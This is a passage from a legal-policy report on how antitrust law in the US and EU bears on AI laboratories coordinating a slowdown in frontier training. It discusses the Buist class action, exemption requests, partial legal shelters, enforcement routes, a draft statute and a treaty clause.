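|---|---|---|
| To ask the government together for a limit | Lawful | The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961 |
| To share incident reports and safety tests | Weighed, and probably lawful | Each company still decides what to train and when |
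| To attend talks about a private limit | Weighed, with some risk | The talks may expose plans or produce an unwritten slowdown |
| To observe a standstill during the talks | Possibly condemned outright | Rivals have agreed to train less |
| To obey a limit that an expert sets | Possibly condemned outright | The expert chooses the figure, but the rivals agreed to obey it |

The standstill and the expert's limit make the sample contract between three laboratories enforceable, but they are also its riskiest terms under antitrust law. The laboratories could reduce the risk by instead negotiating a joint proposal for the government to adopt, though they would then have no private limit to enforce if the government did nothing.

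### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay on pacing, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that a slowdown makes those subscriptions less valuable.

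The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' public replies as acceptance. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses. Their evidence of intent is that Amodei asked for a government waiver and the companies went ahead without one. Altman wrote that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption, and his policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

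The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI could kill everyone if profit-seeking companies control safety through private agreements. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the plaintiffs as saying that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", an argument close to the Supreme Court's reasoning in the engineers' case. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that they call the plan a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own accountability with collective restraint. They do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

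The plaintiffs want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial. As an invented example, if 20 million subscribers each paid $240 a year and a jury found that the slowdown had cost them 5% of that value for one year, their loss would be $240 million and the tripled award would be $720 million. Any one of the four companies could have to pay all of it.

The public exchanges of September 2026 were too vague to form a contract, but an antitrust "agreement" doesn't require consideration, definite terms or an intention to be legally bound. A common understanding is enough, and in 1939 the Supreme Court inferred one because film distributors had received the same proposal and acted on it. The companies can reply that they welcomed a general aim and kept making their own decisions. They can also challenge the plaintiffs to show that anything slowed down. METR's finding that Anthropic's models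 were improving about twice as fast as before would make it hard for subscribers to prove a loss.

To win, the plaintiffs must prove that the companies agreed to slow down, as a safety advocate would want, and they would then ask the judge to forbid that agreement. The companies have a legal reason to deny that they ever committed to slowing down.

The dispute so far has been about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let the company separate itself, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

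### The dispute over an exemption

The laboratories were worried about antitrust law before the lawsuit. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside frontier laboratories that working together would attract antitrust regulators, and quotes Anthropic asking for guidance on what coordination the law permits. In June 2026, Nicholas Felstead warned in Lawfare that antitrust law might prevent even a verified pause. Amodei then asked in his essay for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. By October, companies had approached Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

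Officials were unsympathetic. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that today's leading companies would use it to keep out competitors. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant one. Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). The fear of entrenchment has some basis, because capping training runs at the size of the leader's largest would stop other companies from overtaking it by training a larger model.

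Others think an exemption is unnecessary. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety, according to an article on Mondaq. Stanley Woodward, who now leads the division, invited laboratories with concerns to come and discuss them. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also sees more room for joint work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

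The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports a similar split among antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. One pointed to industries that had set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that, given the ruling in the engineers' case, agencies could lawfully weigh safety against lost competition, and thought guidance would be easier to correct than a statute. A third preferred direct regulation of frontier AI, arguing that developers had already shown that their incentives would not keep it safe.

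The two sides are partly discussing different conduct. Existing law leaves room for companies to share warnings about dangerous behaviour, test each other's models and publish common methods, but that doesn't mean three rivals can agree to cap their training runs. Companies that want only to share warnings, test models and publish methods probably need guidance, while those that want an enforceable limit need stronger protection than an official's assurance.

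### Partial shelters

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research ventures in two ways. Judges must weigh a venture's effects instead of condemning it outright, and companies that notify the government within 90 days of signing a written agreement are liable only for actual damages instead of triple damages. In the invented example above, the award would fall from $720 million to $240 million. A joint laboratory for testing safety methods would fit the Act well. But the Act generally excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, except to protect confidential information, so it probably would not cover a ceiling on each company's own training.

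A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the antitrust division intends to challenge the plan. The department relaunched this programme on 8 July 2026. Four weeks later it withdrew a letter it had given in 1987 to Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on voting (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). Even if a letter stands, private plaintiffs can still sue, so a letter could not have prevented the *Buist* lawsuit.

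The department was also considering new guidance on AI safety. One model is a 2014 statement in which the department and the FTC told companies that properly designed exchanges of cyber-threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to the Mondaq article, that statement covered technical details such as attack signatures, not companies' output or strategy. Guidance can persuade a judge in a private lawsuit, but it cannot exempt companies from antitrust law.

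**Legislation.** Congress could protect talks on a limit from antitrust law and require a public body to approve the result. This would give the companies certainty without letting them set their own limit. The president already has a narrower power under section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets him invite companies to make a voluntary agreement to meet a threat to national defence. Companies that follow an approved agreement gain an antitrust defence. Officials must supervise the meetings, and the attorney general must find that a less anticompetitive agreement would not achieve the same purpose. The government used this power for medical supplies in 2020. Using it for AI would require a president willing to find that frontier training poses such a threat, and in September Trump rejected the laboratories' calls for regulation.

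The sample contract takes effect only after antitrust clearance. The clearance should come from a statute or an approved agreement under section 708, because a review letter would leave the laboratories open to class actions.

### How European law differs

European Union (EU) competition law can apply to American laboratories because they sell their models in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU prohibits agreements that restrict competition and expressly mentions limits on "technical development". It also makes such agreements void.

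The European Commission applied this rule in 2021 to BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group. They had jointly developed a system for cleaning diesel exhaust, then agreed not to compete by cleaning it more thoroughly than the law required, partly by agreeing on the size of the tanks that held the cleaning fluid. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the arrangement. The companies could lawfully develop the technology together, but they could not agree to use less than its full potential. A regulator could likewise allow joint safety research but prohibit a joint ceiling on capability.

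Article 101(3) gives the laboratories a defence that American law lacks. It permits even a serious restriction of competition if the agreement improves production or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. Under guidelines from 2023, the Commission can count benefits to a wider group if that group largely overlaps with the customers in the market. Avoiding an AI catastrophe would benefit those customers along with everyone else, so safety has a clearer place in the analysis than in the United States.

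The companies would still have to prove those benefits and show that no company could achieve them alone. A slowdown by every leading company might leave too little competition. The Commission cannot imprison executives, but it can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. An American exemption would not bind the Commission, so companies should also seek its informal guidance.

### Who besides a rival could enforce the duty

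Even a lawful contract among laboratories would depend on one of them being willing to enforce it. Legislators, governments and customers have other ways to hold a company to a promise to negotiate.

| Route | Who can sue | What they can obtain | How a company could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute or licence condition | A regulator or attorney general, and members of the public if the statute allows it | An order to take part, fines or loss of the licence | Attend without bargaining seriously, move training abroad or lobby for repeal |
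| Contract with a government | That government, and sometimes a whistleblower | An order, damages or the end of the contract | Refuse the contract, or persuade a later government to waive the duty |
| Consumer-protection action | The FTC, state attorneys general, and customers who lost money | An injunction, refunds and sometimes penalties | Keep the pledge vague, or withdraw it openly before breaking it |

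**Statutes and licences.** American law already obliges some companies to negotiate. Under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, established telephone companies must negotiate in good faith with rivals that want to connect to their networks. If the talks fail, either side can ask a state commission to arbitrate from the 135th day after the request to negotiate, and the commission must decide within nine months of that request. The statute thus sets a deadline and a default rule, which a duty to negotiate lacks on its own. Television stations, which need a federal licence, must also negotiate in good faith with the companies that carry their channels. In 2021 regulators fined 18 stations about $9 million in total for failing to do so with AT&T.

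A statute on frontier training could read:

> (a) Within thirty days after the Measurement Panel finds that any AI model has a time horizon of 50 hours or more, the Secretary of Commerce must open talks on a limit on frontier training.
>
> (b) Every developer that has completed a training run above 10^26 FLOP must attend the talks and submit a written proposal every thirty days.
>
> (c) If the developers have not agreed within 120 days on a limit that the Secretary approves, the Secretary must set one.
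>
> (d) Taking part in the talks, or obeying a limit that the Secretary has approved or set, does not violate the antitrust laws.
>
> (e) The U.S. Attorney General or any state attorney general may ask a court to enforce this section.

Paragraph (c) gives a company little reason to stall unless it expects a friendly Secretary. Congress could also let private citizens sue, as it did for air pollution, but federal courts hear suits only from people with a concrete injury of their own, which someone worried about a future catastrophe would struggle to show. Letting state attorneys general sue would avoid relying on a single federal official.

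A state could pass a similar law. State legislators asked laboratories in September for a jointly negotiated pacing framework, but that request gives no antitrust protection. The Supreme Court shields private conduct from antitrust law only if a state clearly adopts a policy of displacing competition and actively supervises the result, so the state would have to review the limit itself.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI already provides a less direct means of enforcement. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company's framework included a promise to join talks, the attorney general could seek a penalty if the company broke it. The company could remove the promise, however, by amending the framework and publishing its reasons within 30 days.

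**Contracts with governments.** A government that buys AI services or leases land for a data centre could make participation in talks a condition of the contract. If the company stayed away, the government could terminate the contract or sue. Members of the public usually couldn't sue. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), drug companies had signed agreements with the federal government to limit the prices they charged certain clinics, and the Supreme Court refused to let a county that ran some of those clinics sue for overcharging. A contract could name a charity or a state as a beneficiary with its own right to sue, but the government would have to agree to share control over enforcement.

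If a company seeks government payment by falsely certifying that it is negotiating, the False Claims Act lets a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf and receive part of the money recovered. This gives employees a reason to report sham negotiations, but only where the certification mattered to the government's decision to pay.

**Consumer-protection law.** A company that advertises a promise it does not keep may have deceived its customers. The FTC can act against deception, and each state has its own law against it. A customer suing in California generally has to show that they lost money because of the deception. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's highest court held that Nike's public statements about conditions in its factories could count as commercial speech, even though they appeared in press releases and letters. Nike later settled for $1.5 million. AI companies therefore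 cannot assume that a safety pledge is outside consumer law just because it appears in an essay.

Precise claims are easier to enforce. In November 2026 a federal judge let customers pursue claims that Anthropic had misled them by advertising "5x or 20x more usage" for its premium plans, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing*. He dismissed their claim under California's unfair competition law but let them amend it. A subscriber could test "20x" against a usage log, and could also check whether a company kept a promise such as "we will join talks by 1 March 2027." "We want to slow down" is too vague to check this way. Even with the dated promise, the subscriber would still have to show that it affected the decision to pay.

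Regulators can also turn a vague pledge into a precise order. Facebook accepted an FTC order in 2012 after the agency accused it of breaking privacy promises, then paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019 for violating that order. An FTC order on a broken AI pledge could require the company to attend talks, but waiting seven years for a penalty, as in Facebook's case, would be too long.

Some nonprofits have sued without relying on a pledge. On 12 November they asked a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI that can escape human control (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). The defendants are Meta and the four companies that are also being sued in *Buist* for agreeing to slow down. A statute could settle both lawsuits by specifying what the companies must do.

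### Carrying a treaty duty to companies

A treaty between the United States and China would bind the two governments, but even a standstill in it would apply to AI laboratories only through domestic law.

In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that neither a judgment of the International Court of Justice nor an instruction from President George W. Bush bound Texas without a law from Congress. The judgment required the United States to review the convictions of a group of Mexican prisoners, and Bush had told state courts to comply. Texas executed one of the prisoners, José Medellín, that August. Likewise, if a tribunal ruled that the United States had broken an AI standstill, an American judge could not stop a training run on the basis of that ruling without a law from Congress.

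Chemical companies face international inspections because governments wrote the Chemical Weapons Convention into their own law. The United States ratified the treaty in April 1997 but didn't pass the statute implementing it until October 1998, eighteen months later. At the current pace, AI time horizons would grow 32-fold in that time. China could probably move faster, since its regulators already require companies to register generative AI services before offering them to the public.

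The agreement proposed for the two countries should therefore require the domestic rules to be ready first:

> 29. Before this Agreement enters into force, each Party shall adopt laws that require every developer in its territory to comply with the testing duties in paragraph 12 and the ceiling in paragraph 20. Those laws shall allow a court or regulator to stop a training run that exceeds the ceiling.

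If a statute imposes the ceiling directly, the laboratories do not have to agree with one another, so the main antitrust problem disappears. But paragraph 29 also lets a reluctant legislature delay the whole agreement. The duty to negotiate needs no new law, so the governments could let it take effect on signature and apply paragraph 29 only to the rules on testing and training.
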